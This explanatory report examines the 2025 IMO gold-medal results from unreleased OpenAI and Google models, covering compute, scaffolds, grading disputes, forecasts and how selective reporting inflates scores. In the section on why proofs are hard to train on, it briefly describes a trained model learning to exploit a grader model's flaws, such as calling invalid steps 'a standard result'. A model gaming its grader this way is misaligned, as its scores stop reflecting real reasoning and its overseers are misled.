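# Unreleased experimental models in mathematics and programming competitions

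## The contests, and the ways an unreleased model can be ahead

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that one of their models had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school pupils. That score earned human contestants a gold medal. Nobody outside the two companies could use either model. In an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI described an experimental research model and wrote that the company did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google would give a version of its model to trusted testers first and to paying subscribers later.

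An experimental model here is one that its developer has tested and described but does not offer to users. A public model is one that anyone can use, free or paid, on the date in question. People at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, as OpenAI's Noam Brown remarked in a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 19 July. Contests give outsiders a partial view of that gap, but how much they can learn from a score depends on the contest and on what the company ran to get it.

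### The contests

The IMO dates from 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. On each of two days, they have 4.5 hours to solve three problems by writing proofs, which are complete arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. Human graders mark each proof from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, as Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained in a preview of the 2025 contest. Each day normally has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The hard ones, Problems 3 and 6, are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

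Medal thresholds change every year because they depend on how the human contestants score. Roughly the top 8 percent get gold, the next 16 percent silver and the next 24 percent bronze. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, gold in 2025 required 35 points, silver 28 and bronze 19, and 72 of the 630 contestants won gold. Gold had required 29 points the year before and 24 in 2021. Both AI models scored exactly 35 in 2025, with five full proofs and no points on the sixth problem, so one point less would have meant silver.

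This report also covers three programming contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the IMO's counterpart for young programmers. According to the IOI's statistics, 330 contestants at the 2025 contest in Bolivia faced six tasks worth 100 points each, and a gold medal required 438.30 of the 600 points. The ICPC World Finals are for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours and are ranked by the number of problems they solve. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, run by the Japanese contest site AtCoder, include a heuristic division in which contestants spend about ten hours on one optimisation problem. They are ranked by how good their solutions are, since nobody expects a perfect one. In all three contests, a computer runs the submitted code and calculates the score, so the disputes about human grading that surround the IMO results mostly don't arise.

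### Training, computation and proofs

The 2025 entries were large language models, which first learn from huge amounts of text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works best when scoring is quick and easy. In the AIME, an American mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check any number of attempts. Proofs run to pages and, Brown said, take experts hours to grade. Burnham gave this as the reason language models in mid-2025 were good at short-answer mathematics but still poor at proofs.

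One way around the difficulty is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In natural language, one could prove this by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b, so that their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. A person then has to decide whether the proof is good enough. In Lean, the claim becomes `Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)`, and a computer checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules, rejecting it if there is a gap.

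The drawbacks are that a person or program must first translate the problem into Lean, and that there is far less human-written Lean to learn from than ordinary mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview, Wei gave another reason for staying with prose: much more of the world is open to informal reasoning than to formalisation. Formal methods nevertheless kept producing results. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that used Lean to reach gold level on the same 2025 problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two formal provers that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

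Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. A model can use it in sequence, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or in parallel, by running many copies at once. Brown said that OpenAI's earlier model o1 took seconds, its Deep Research tool minutes, and the olympiad model hours. He also told the podcast that the team had scaled up parallel computation.

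An unreleased model can also be ahead because of its scaffold, a program around the model that makes it draft, check, revise or choose among answers. A scaffold might ask for a proof, give it to a second copy of the model to check for mistakes, and send the mistakes back for a rewrite until the second copy finds none. Best-of-n selection is simpler. The system produces n answers and submits the one that a judge, usually another model, rates highest.

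### Three sources of a lead

Suppose a company's internal system solves five olympiad problems and its public model solves two. The internal model may have had better training, the company may have used far more computation on each problem, or it may have built a better scaffold, possibly around the public model itself.

Only better training puts the model itself ahead. An outsider with enough money can run a public model for longer or in more copies, and an outsider who can program can write a scaffold. If the gap closes when the public model has the same computation and an equal scaffold, the company's advantage was its budget or software. If the gap remains, it comes from the trained model, and the public has to wait for a release. The release lag is the time from the announcement of an unreleased model's result to the day the public can use a model that does as well.

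The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point about human contestants, in a post that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes at length. He imagined the same six students competing under a different format. They might get several days per problem, or a time machine that fits months of thinking into 4.5 hours. They might work on one problem together and tell each other about dead ends. Their team leader might reword the questions, give hints, or collect six solutions and submit the best. Students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could then reach gold reliably, and every proof would still be their own work. The time machine corresponds to test-time compute, and most of the other changes correspond to a scaffold.

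In one item on Tao's list, the leader quietly withdraws the team if no student finds a satisfactory solution, and nobody learns that it took part. Unlike the other items, this removes failures from the record without improving the students' ability, so the average published result looks better than the average attempt. Before the contest, Burnham had raised the same possibility about Google, noting that the company might publish a result only if it was impressive enough.

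The three sources are hard to separate. A model has to learn to make use of ten hours, and one whose training rewarded quick answers may get little from the extra time, so some of the apparent gain from computation may come from training. The same may be true of the gain from a scaffold that relies on the model to find its own mistakes. Google's 2025 entry drew on all three sources. Luong and Lockhart mention additional reinforcement learning, a method for exploring several solutions in parallel, and a curated collection of good solutions together with general hints on olympiad problems. An outsider cannot tell from the total of 35 points how much each of these contributed.

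It is also unclear how much selection among answers is fair. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had a public bet on an olympiad gold, posted his terms before the contest on the play-money prediction market Manifold, on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Under his terms, a system could generate many candidate proofs and choose among them, provided it finished each day's problems within 4.5 hours. A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report whichever one got gold, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. These terms are sensible, but an outsider can check very few of them.

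### The 2024 silver medal

Google DeepMind had missed gold by one point the year before. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems scored 28 points, against a threshold of 29. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts by rule. It proved the one geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal notation. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system could solve 84 percent of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of these was Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

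AlphaProof used Lean as the grader for its reinforcement learning. One network translated about a million problems from prose into formal statements. A second searched for a proof or a disproof of each, and every proof that Lean accepted went back into training, so that later rounds could reach harder problems. The loop also ran during the contest. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system then set aside its general stock of 80 million problems and trained only on the problem at hand and variants of it. Because this training took place while the system was working on the problem, it also counts as test-time compute.

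The conditions were very different from a contestant's. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and solving one problem took minutes while others took up to three days. Burnham did not think the time mattered much, since engineering can usually reduce it later. He was bothered by how AlphaProof had solved Problem 6. It applied the given condition over and over, essentially doing a long and tedious case analysis, whereas a human would prove a few abstract properties of the function and build on them. None of the seven solutions in the official grading guide looks like AlphaProof's. The two problems it missed did not seem to be solvable this way.

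Medals are an awkward measure here because the cutoffs change from year to year. A score of 28 would have won gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but in 2025 it was the lowest score that earned silver. The seven-point gain from 2024 to 2025 understates the change, because Google's 2025 model read the official problem texts, wrote its proofs in prose and finished within the contest's time limit. Google had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, but said only that it showed "great promise".

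### What forecasters expected for 2025

Early forecasts put an AI gold medal a long way off. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* lists median predictions of 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, gives his own estimate of the chance of a gold by 2025 as under 8 percent, and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as over 16 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports estimates from a tournament the same year of 2.3 percent for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 8.6 percent for experts in the field.

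In July 2025, even though AI already had a silver medal, prediction markets put the chance of gold before the end of the year at just under 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, which adds that the markets' criteria were slightly stricter than the result OpenAI reported. The stricter criteria probably matter a good deal. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification from the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, and the contract shown in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* relied on the Grand Challenge and a related prize. The Grand Challenge called for the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest, so a trader could expect a secret model to reach gold and still sensibly bet against these contracts.

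Odds were higher in markets without that condition. Christiano's bet traded at 45 percent at one point before the result, and Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which accepted formal or natural-language proofs within the human time limit, at 38 percent. The 20 percent figure therefore overstates how surprising the result was, though the odds of gold were below 50 percent even in these looser markets.

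Burnham made separate forecasts for the two kinds of system, which makes them more informative than a market price. He gave AlphaProof, or Google's best system of that type, a 70 percent chance of gold. He gave a 60 percent chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5 percent chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a clearly creative solution. Two language models then solved Problem 3, though it was easy for its slot that year. Burnham had expected a result this strong to come from a system like AlphaProof rather than a general language model.

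The result surprised many researchers at OpenAI too, Brown wrote. He recalled on the podcast that about two months before the contest, he offered to bet a colleague that the team would get gold. The colleague put the chance at under one third and declined only because betting against the team seemed like bad form. If he is right about the surprise, the lead was recent even from the perspective of people inside the company.

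These odds are weak evidence of what the public could use. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was directly about public access, and counted an AI as accessible if even some people unconnected with its developer could run it. The market resolved to "no" on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement.

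## What OpenAI and Google said about their 2025 olympiad systems

Almost everything known about how the two systems worked comes from the people who built them. OpenAI's account consists of its staff's posts on X in the days after the contest, a statement to journalists and two interviews. Google published a blog post on 21 July 2025 and a paper that November, followed by a researcher's podcast interview in January 2026 and a second blog post in February. Both companies disclosed more about the test conditions than about the systems.

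### OpenAI's account

Wei announced OpenAI's result on 19 July in a thread that Willison (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei wrote that the model worked under the same rules and time limits as human contestants, and that it read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language, without tools or internet access. He also wrote that three former IMO medalists graded the proofs for OpenAI. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a post in which Brown said that the model also did not retrieve documents while working.

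In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said the team waited until the students had finished and the problems were online before starting the model at about 1 a.m. He went to bed, while Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu stayed up to read its partial progress. Brown said even someone who could not follow the mathematics could tell roughly how things were going, because the model wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and added question marks when it was not.

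Wei credited the score to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. On the podcast, Brown said the parallel part of that computation had a "multi-agent component". This suggests that several copies of the model worked on a problem and exchanged or judged one another's results, but Brown said the team probably could not discuss the exact techniques.

Hsu said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the team gave the model long thinking times late in the project. She remembered an evaluation on an internal test set that took a long time to run because the team was now letting the model think for hours. Wei graded the results himself, and the progress made Hsu think gold might be within reach.

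The core team was Wei, Hsu and Brown, and Brown said Wei did most of the work. The ideas had started coming together about six months before the interview, and the push for this olympiad took the last couple of months. Wei said the result depended on OpenAI's pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference staff, so the three were adding the last part to something a much larger group had already built.

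### Why proofs are harder to train on than answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If the answer to an AIME problem is 204, the scoring program only has to check for that number, however persuasive the reasoning is. Proofs can't be scored this way, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have almost nothing in common, and an incorrect proof may differ from a correct one by a single reversed inequality.

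Guessing an answer is often much easier than proving it, so rewarding only correct final answers may not produce good reasoning. In Google's November paper, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and on 30 hard problems that required full proofs, which human experts graded. Grok 4, a public model from xAI, got 73.1 percent of the short answers right but earned only 18.6 percent of the points for proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 65.6 and 20.0 percent. The proof problems were probably harder on average, so bad reasoning doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, the score of Google's olympiad system fell only from 80.0 to 65.7 percent.

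The alternative is to have a person or a model grade every proof. People are too slow. In June 2025, according to The Decoder, Tao said of this kind of training that "you can't hire enough humans" to do the grading. A second model can grade quickly, but it makes mistakes, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. Suppose the grader tends to accept an invalid step when the text calls it "a standard result". Attempts that use the phrase will then score well, and the trained model will use it more. In Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, the researcher Alex Meiburg complained that existing models already had this habit.

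OpenAI's most important technical claim is that it found a way to score proofs well enough to train a model on the scores. Hsu listed the ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers among the things that contributed most, but she did not explain how the grading worked.

Google has said more about grading, but only for testing models. Luong and colleagues built an automatic proof grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They also built a simpler grader for short answers, which agreed with human experts about 99 percent of the time. They call the proof grader a reasonable proxy for experts but not a perfect substitute, and they relied on human grades for their main results. They do not say whether a similar grader also supplied the rewards during training.

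### The unanswered sixth problem

OpenAI's model gave no solution to Problem 6. When the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether the gold-medal systems had submitted wrong answers to it, Wei replied that the model "knew" it did not have a correct solution. He called this ability one of the early signs that had excited the team about the research. Hsu said on the podcast that the team had put a lot of computation into the problem and the model ended with "No answer".

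Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models gave convincing wrong answers, which they then had to check carefully. A model that admits failure saves them that work. The same ability would also make parallel attempts far more useful. If each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97 percent. A system that can't tell good proofs from bad ones has to pick at random and stays at 10 percent, while one that reliably rejects bad proofs gets nearly to 97 percent.

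However, the evidence that OpenAI's model could do this is limited. It comes mainly from one olympiad problem, on which a blank page and a worthless proof both score zero. Wei put "knew" in quotation marks and said he would not go into much detail about the setup. The output could have been the same "No answer" if a program around the model had rejected every candidate proof.

Brown also gave the example of a Stanford mathematics professor who had been sending him the same hard problem after each release of a reasoning model. Brown said the new model still could not solve it but recognised that it couldn't. He claimed only that the model admits ignorance "more frequently". OpenAI did not publish how often the model submitted wrong proofs or how often it held back correct ones, and both rates are needed to judge the claim properly.

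### Google's account

Luong and Lockhart described their system as an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons longer about hard problems. Unlike OpenAI, they did not say whether it had internet access or could run code.

The main technique they named is parallel thinking. An ordinary reasoning model writes a single chain of thought, trying another idea when one fails. In parallel thinking, the system starts several chains on the same problem at once, then compares and combines their results into one final answer.

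Combining chains makes this more than best-of-n selection. Problem 1 in 2025 was to find every possible value of a number k in a certain arrangement of lines. If one chain found an arrangement for each value that works and another proved that all other values are impossible, best-of-n selection would submit only half of the solution, while a system that combines chains could submit a complete proof. Luong and Lockhart did not explain how their system combined them.

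In Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026), Yi Tay, who led the model's training with three others, linked parallel thinking to an older technique called self-consistency. In the simplest form of self-consistency, a system samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. This doesn't work for proofs, which almost never match word for word, and Tay said the idea was more nuanced than a majority vote.

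Google's extra reinforcement learning used multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. A shorter list from the company, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also quotes, includes more thinking time, the curated corpus of solutions and the general hints. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the model had "access to" the corpus, which could mean that Google put worked solutions directly into the model's instructions or that the model searched a collection during the exam. The hints could have been anything from advice to try small cases first to a page of tactics for a particular kind of problem. Google has not published the corpus or the hints.

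The preparation took a lot of human work. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 people by name for providing data and evaluations. Luong and colleagues report that human experts graded proofs by many of Google's internal models, and their paper includes 1,000 of these graded proofs. They say the benchmarks played "a crucial role" in the gold medal.

Tay also helped separate the sources of Google's lead by agreeing with his interviewer that the Deep Think mode Google launched for the public was basically the olympiad model with some settings turned down. The full setting was expensive to run, so Google gave it to some mathematicians and gave most users a lighter one. Luong and colleagues tested both versions on the 30 hard proof problems. The olympiad system earned 65.7 percent of the points and the public one 37.6 percent. On the 18 problems that medalists had written specially for the test, they earned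 61.1 and 31.7 percent.

If Tay is right, most or all of that 28-point gap came from how Google ran the model rather than from better training, so a customer with the same model and a bigger budget could in principle have closed it. This is probably the best evidence available on the question, but Tay was speaking loosely, and the paper does not list the settings for either version. Google had also used these problems while developing the olympiad system, which may have inflated its score.

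*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Google's February post, gives some support to this reading. It plots scores on the same proof problems against test-time compute, and the July 2025 version's scores rise steadily with more compute. The January 2026 version scores higher throughout, however, so compute is not the only factor.

### How much of the work was for the olympiad

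OpenAI presented its model as much less specialised than Google's. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that the company had done "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes a company statement that describes the model as the same kind OpenAI trains for language, coding and science. Willison contrasted OpenAI's claim with Google's mention of its corpus and hints.

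OpenAI, like Google, gave its model carefully chosen mathematics. Brown wrote that over several months OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data. The clearest difference is that Google also supplied some material separately from training. OpenAI told journalists that the team had not initially planned to enter, whereas Wei told Scientific American that they had wanted to make "a mad dash" for the IMO. Both accounts can be true if the technique came first and the olympiad became a target once the technique showed promise. Wei and Brown described roughly this order of events on the podcast.

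Tworek also wrote that there was no "evaluation harness", meaning no special program around the model. This seems to conflict with the multi-agent component Brown described. But Brown said the parallel techniques were general-purpose ones that OpenAI had used or planned to use in other systems, so Tworek may have meant only that nobody wrote a program specifically for this contest. Even so, a general-purpose scaffold may have contributed to the score.

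In the Lean forum thread, Andy Jiang pointed out that a general method can produce a specialised model. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by general techniques but could only play Go. He read OpenAI's posts as saying that the techniques should work in other fields, which leaves open whether the company had tuned this model to olympiad problems. He wrote that he would happily believe it hadn't if OpenAI published a paper on its methods.

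Tworek offered some evidence that the techniques transfer to very different kinds of work. He wrote that OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system to train the olympiad model, its entry in the AtCoder finals and ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. But a shared training system does not mean that the olympiad model itself could do all three kinds of work.

### How old the lead was

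Brown wrote that people at leading companies usually know where the frontier is months before the public, but that this result was "brand new" and used recently developed techniques. If so, the public heard about it almost as soon as OpenAI had it. This fits Hsu's recollection that even a month or two before the contest, it felt as if the model would have to improve quite a bit.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in the same week as the olympiad result. According to The Decoder, Tworek said the agent ran on an earlier version of the olympiad model, built on an older base model (the model before reinforcement learning). The training system had therefore existed long enough for OpenAI to turn an earlier version of its output into a product.

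The two accounts are compatible because the dates in them refer to different parts of the work. The shared training system was the oldest part, though nobody gave its age. Wei's ideas for hard-to-verify tasks started coming together around the beginning of 2025, the thinking time grew to hours towards the end of the project, and the score was a few days old in July. OpenAI's private lead that month was therefore anywhere from a few days to half a year or more, depending on which part one counts from. About two months seems the most useful figure, because Brown was willing to bet on gold by then. The team must therefore have had decent evidence that its model could write proofs well, while outsiders had none.

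The surprise inside OpenAI is weaker evidence than it seems that the result was new. On the podcast, Brown said that colleagues had been sceptical of Wei's idea from the start and remained a little sceptical after the results began to look strong. Some may have been surprised in July because they had discounted earlier evidence. A company also benefits from calling a result brand new, since this makes progress look faster and avoids the question of why nobody outside had heard of it.

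OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5 when Wei announced the olympiad result, but Hsu said that GPT-5 did not include the new methods. Brown said it would take time to incorporate them more broadly into OpenAI's models and deploy them. A newly released model can therefore already be behind what its developer has in the laboratory, even when the developer releases models regularly and is not deliberately holding the better one back.

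Tay said that training Google's olympiad version also took little time, "maybe a week or so", on top of an effort that had been running since before the 2024 silver medal. Tay added that nobody really knew beforehand whether it would get gold. The underlying ability may have existed before that week. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

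### What the companies left out

The later interviews, paper and blog post provided some of the missing details, nearly all of them about Google's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, still cites only Wei's original announcement for the OpenAI system. The table shows what each company has said about the main unknowns.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
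| Total computation or cost | No figure; "hours" of thinking | No figure; a graph with a relative scale |
| Number of parallel attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| How attempts became one answer | A "multi-agent component" | Solutions explored and combined |
| Model size | Not stated | Not stated |
| Base model | Newer than the one behind ChatGPT agent | An "advanced" Gemini |
| How training scored proofs | Not stated | Not stated |

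9to5Google (2025) noticed that Google named Gemini 2.5 Pro as Deep Think's base model in May but wrote only "advanced Gemini" in its July post.

Outsiders can do little more than guess at the cost. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* guesses, with 80 percent confidence, that the run cost over $1 million. It reasons that a company able to get the result for that much would have paid it, and that this would become possible before any cheaper way did. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than details of the actual run. In the Lean forum thread, David Michael Roberts asked how much energy the solutions had taken, since a nine-hour limit means little if the hardware is unlimited.

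The amount of computation and the number of attempts matter most for judging the lead, because one copy of a much better model and thousands of copies of a slightly better one could both score 35 points. Neither company has said how many models or complete runs it tried before choosing which proofs to present. Wei wrote that OpenAI had evaluated "our models" on the 2025 problems, then described what "the model" solved, though the plural may just be loose wording. Official grading could not show how many Google tried, because the IMO confirmed the answers without validating the system or the process that produced them, as Luong and Lockhart note.

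## Who graded the olympiad proofs, and what the grades certified

IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded Google's five proofs. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs. Both companies then put the proofs online, so anyone can check them. The value of the two grades depends on what IMO marking normally involves, which is more than reading a proof and deciding whether it is right.

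### How the IMO marks a proof

Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach who writes online as vEnhance, helped mark Problem 3 in 2025 and describes the marking process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). Before the exam, the coordinators for each problem try it themselves and write a marking scheme, which lists the kinds of partial progress they expect and the points for each. After the exam, the coordinators and the leaders of the national teams both read the students' scripts, then meet to agree on the marks. Coordinators jokingly compare the leaders to defence lawyers and themselves to prosecutors, but Chen says the meetings are much friendlier than that.

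The coordinators have to write the scheme before they see any scripts, so it never fits perfectly. Chen's team spent a lot of time arguing about one deduction that he doesn't think any student made. The team hadn't prepared for some mistakes students did make, such as giving an example function that was correct except for its value at 2. The Problem 3 scheme was also so strict that he had to call over the head of the marking team several times to confirm it to a leader. He still thought Problem 3 was the cleanest of the six to mark.

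The olympiad's marking schemes are confidential, so an outsider who can judge whether a proof is correct still can't be sure how many points graders would deduct for a small error.

### The two checks

Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" Google's results using the same criteria they used for students' solutions. In the same announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score of 35 and said the graders had found the proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

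Some people who had marked at the contest objected to the word "official". A volunteer who helped with the problem setting and grading wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims were "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. The same post says that employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders at the closing dinner and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes the same scene and points out that real coordination relies on the confidential marking schemes, the leaders' arguments and discussion among the coordinators to keep the marks consistent.

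Neither post names the company with the laptops. *IMO 2025* distinguishes it from the company that had just announced a result, so it was not OpenAI, but it could have been Google or another entrant. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, described a more orderly arrangement, in which the companies that had chosen to cooperate with the IMO met its representatives in person on 16 July. Some of the people who had marked the students' scripts probably also read Google's proofs, having just used the official marking schemes, but without the rest of the usual procedure. The missing steps matter little for a complete proof, because team leaders are there to argue for more points and a complete proof gets all seven anyway.

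OpenAI arranged its own grading. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground partly because readers can agree more easily about whether a proof is correct than about a poem. He wrote that the three former medallists graded each proof independently and that OpenAI finalised a score only after they unanimously agreed. All three may have given full marks from the start, or one may have found a gap and then been persuaded by the others. Wei's announcement doesn't include their names or separate marks.

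Joseph Myers, who was at the contest, wrote that he did not think any of the 91 coordinators there had assessed OpenAI's proofs. His comments are in Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a thread on the forum for Lean users.

### One point from silver

The marking procedure matters more than usual because both systems scored 35, the lowest score that earned gold. According to *IMO medal boundaries*, long-standing rules limit medals to at most half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. That means one gold for every twelve contestants, or about 52 in 2025. But 45 contestants tied on exactly 35 points, as vEnhance notes, and the IMO could not give gold to only some of them. It awarded more than 60 golds with the boundary at 35, and would have awarded fewer than 30 with the boundary at 36. Slightly different results among the students could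 therefore have made 35 a silver-medal score, with no change in the AI proofs.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported Luong's objection to OpenAI's medal claim alongside Wei's account of the grading. Losing one point would have turned the gold into silver. Suppose each of five apparently complete proofs has a 5 percent chance of losing a point under a strict official scheme. The chance that all five keep full marks is 0.95^5, or 77 percent, so the chance of silver is nearly one in four. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, but a careful grader without the scheme could easily be that unsure.

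OpenAI also had no spare points, because its model submitted nothing for Problem 6. Forum users had already argued about how easy it is to get partial credit. In Jiang's thread, Ralph Furman suggested that Google's 2024 score was "morally" a gold, since any student who had solved four problems would surely have earned the one missing point on the other two. Myers disagreed, writing that although leaders are good at asking for points for vaguely relevant work, coordinators are good at refusing them. Partial credit on Problems 3 and 6 is generally hard to get.

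OpenAI posted its proofs on GitHub, so outsiders could check them for mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a full re-marking of all five. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read the companies' proofs of Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks, although OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 goes a long time without making progress. The commenter had not read the Problem 3 proofs and found Problem 2, a geometry problem, unpleasant to read through. Another commenter had looked at some of the proofs and thought they were complete, apart from OpenAI's strange language.

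Graders could have taken points off for the language of OpenAI's proofs. Meiburg wrote in Asher's thread that he had seen some people praise them as efficient and unambiguous, while others said they would mark down a student who wrote that way. One user in Jiang's thread could not understand the proofs and concluded that the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Jiang skimmed some of the proofs and liked the style, but did not check the mathematics.

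None of these readers reported an actual error, so the proofs are probably correct. It is less certain that the IMO's coordinators would have given OpenAI 35 points rather than 34. Losing that point would change the colour of the medal, but the system would still have written five essentially correct proofs and been just as far ahead of the public models. vEnhance considers medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful, and recommends reading the problems and solutions instead.

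### What the IMO could not check

The organisers' closing statement of 19 July, reproduced in Jiang's thread, said that AI companies had privately tested closed models on the year's problems. Dolinar added that the IMO could not confirm how much computation the companies had used, whether people had helped their systems, or whether the results could be reproduced. It could say only that a correct proof is valid, whether a student or an AI model produced it.

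Invigilators watch the students, so the organisers know how long they had and what help they got. For the AI systems, outsiders could read the finished proofs but had to rely on the company's word for everything else. Both companies posted their proofs, but a commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* knew of no place where they had posted their prompts. Another commenter, writing before hearing that the proofs were online, had explained that prompts matter because a few extra words can make a problem much easier, and that a prompt for Problem 4 containing the number 6 would amount to cheating.

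It is unclear whether the two systems had the same time limit. Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google's system finished within "the 4.5-hour competition time limit", whereas Wei described two 4.5-hour sessions for OpenAI's. In another forum thread, Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), Junyan Xu took this to mean that Google had used only one session and OpenAI both, but Google could equally have meant 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Willison wrote that neither system had tools or internet access, but Google's own post does not mention this.

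Myers had described a stricter arrangement in late June, about two weeks before the contest. The coordinators who had marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the AI's attempts at it. A system that made several attempts would itself have to select which ones to submit, within a length limit, so that its developers could not pick the best of a hundred. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, made the same two points in the thread. He also worried that companies with poor results would say nothing.

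According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreement or regulation governed AI companies' participation in the 2025 contest. The coordinator pointed out that, as a result, companies can withhold their zero scores, even though a student's zero on a problem is published.

### How selection raises a score

Tao's imaginary team of students illustrates these gaps: they get extra time, work together, submit only their best solution and can withdraw silently. Each change can raise the reported score a great deal, and graders could not see any of them in the proofs. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and people, unless someone other than the competing teams has chosen the test method. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance, and later added that he had no single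 result in mind. Official marking does not fully address his concern, because Google did not publish its method in advance either.

If a system solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.7^10, or just under 3 percent. A system that submits the best of the ten, and always recognises a correct proof, therefore scores full marks about 97 percent of the time.

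The difference is much larger over a whole contest. With one attempt at each of five such problems, the system solves all five, for 35 points, with probability 0.3^5, or about once in 400 contests. With ten attempts at each and perfect selection, it does so 87 percent of the time.

However, perfect selection is a strong assumption. Suppose the system accepts every correct proof but also one in five of the wrong ones, and submits an accepted proof at random. For every 100 attempts, it accepts 30 correct proofs and 14 wrong ones. Its success rate on a problem is about 68 percent instead of 97, and its chance of solving all five problems is about 15 percent.

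The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. The 30 percent could instead be an average over many problems, with the system always finding the key idea for three in ten and never for the rest. Ten attempts would then be no better than one. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, so the calculation gives an upper limit on what selection can do.

Silent withdrawal works differently because it needs no judgement about proofs. If ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of a gold-medal score and announce a result only if they get one, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one announcement. A reader who sees only the announcements would think these systems reliably win gold, when each fails nine times in ten. The same goes for a single company that runs the whole exam ten times and reports its best run.

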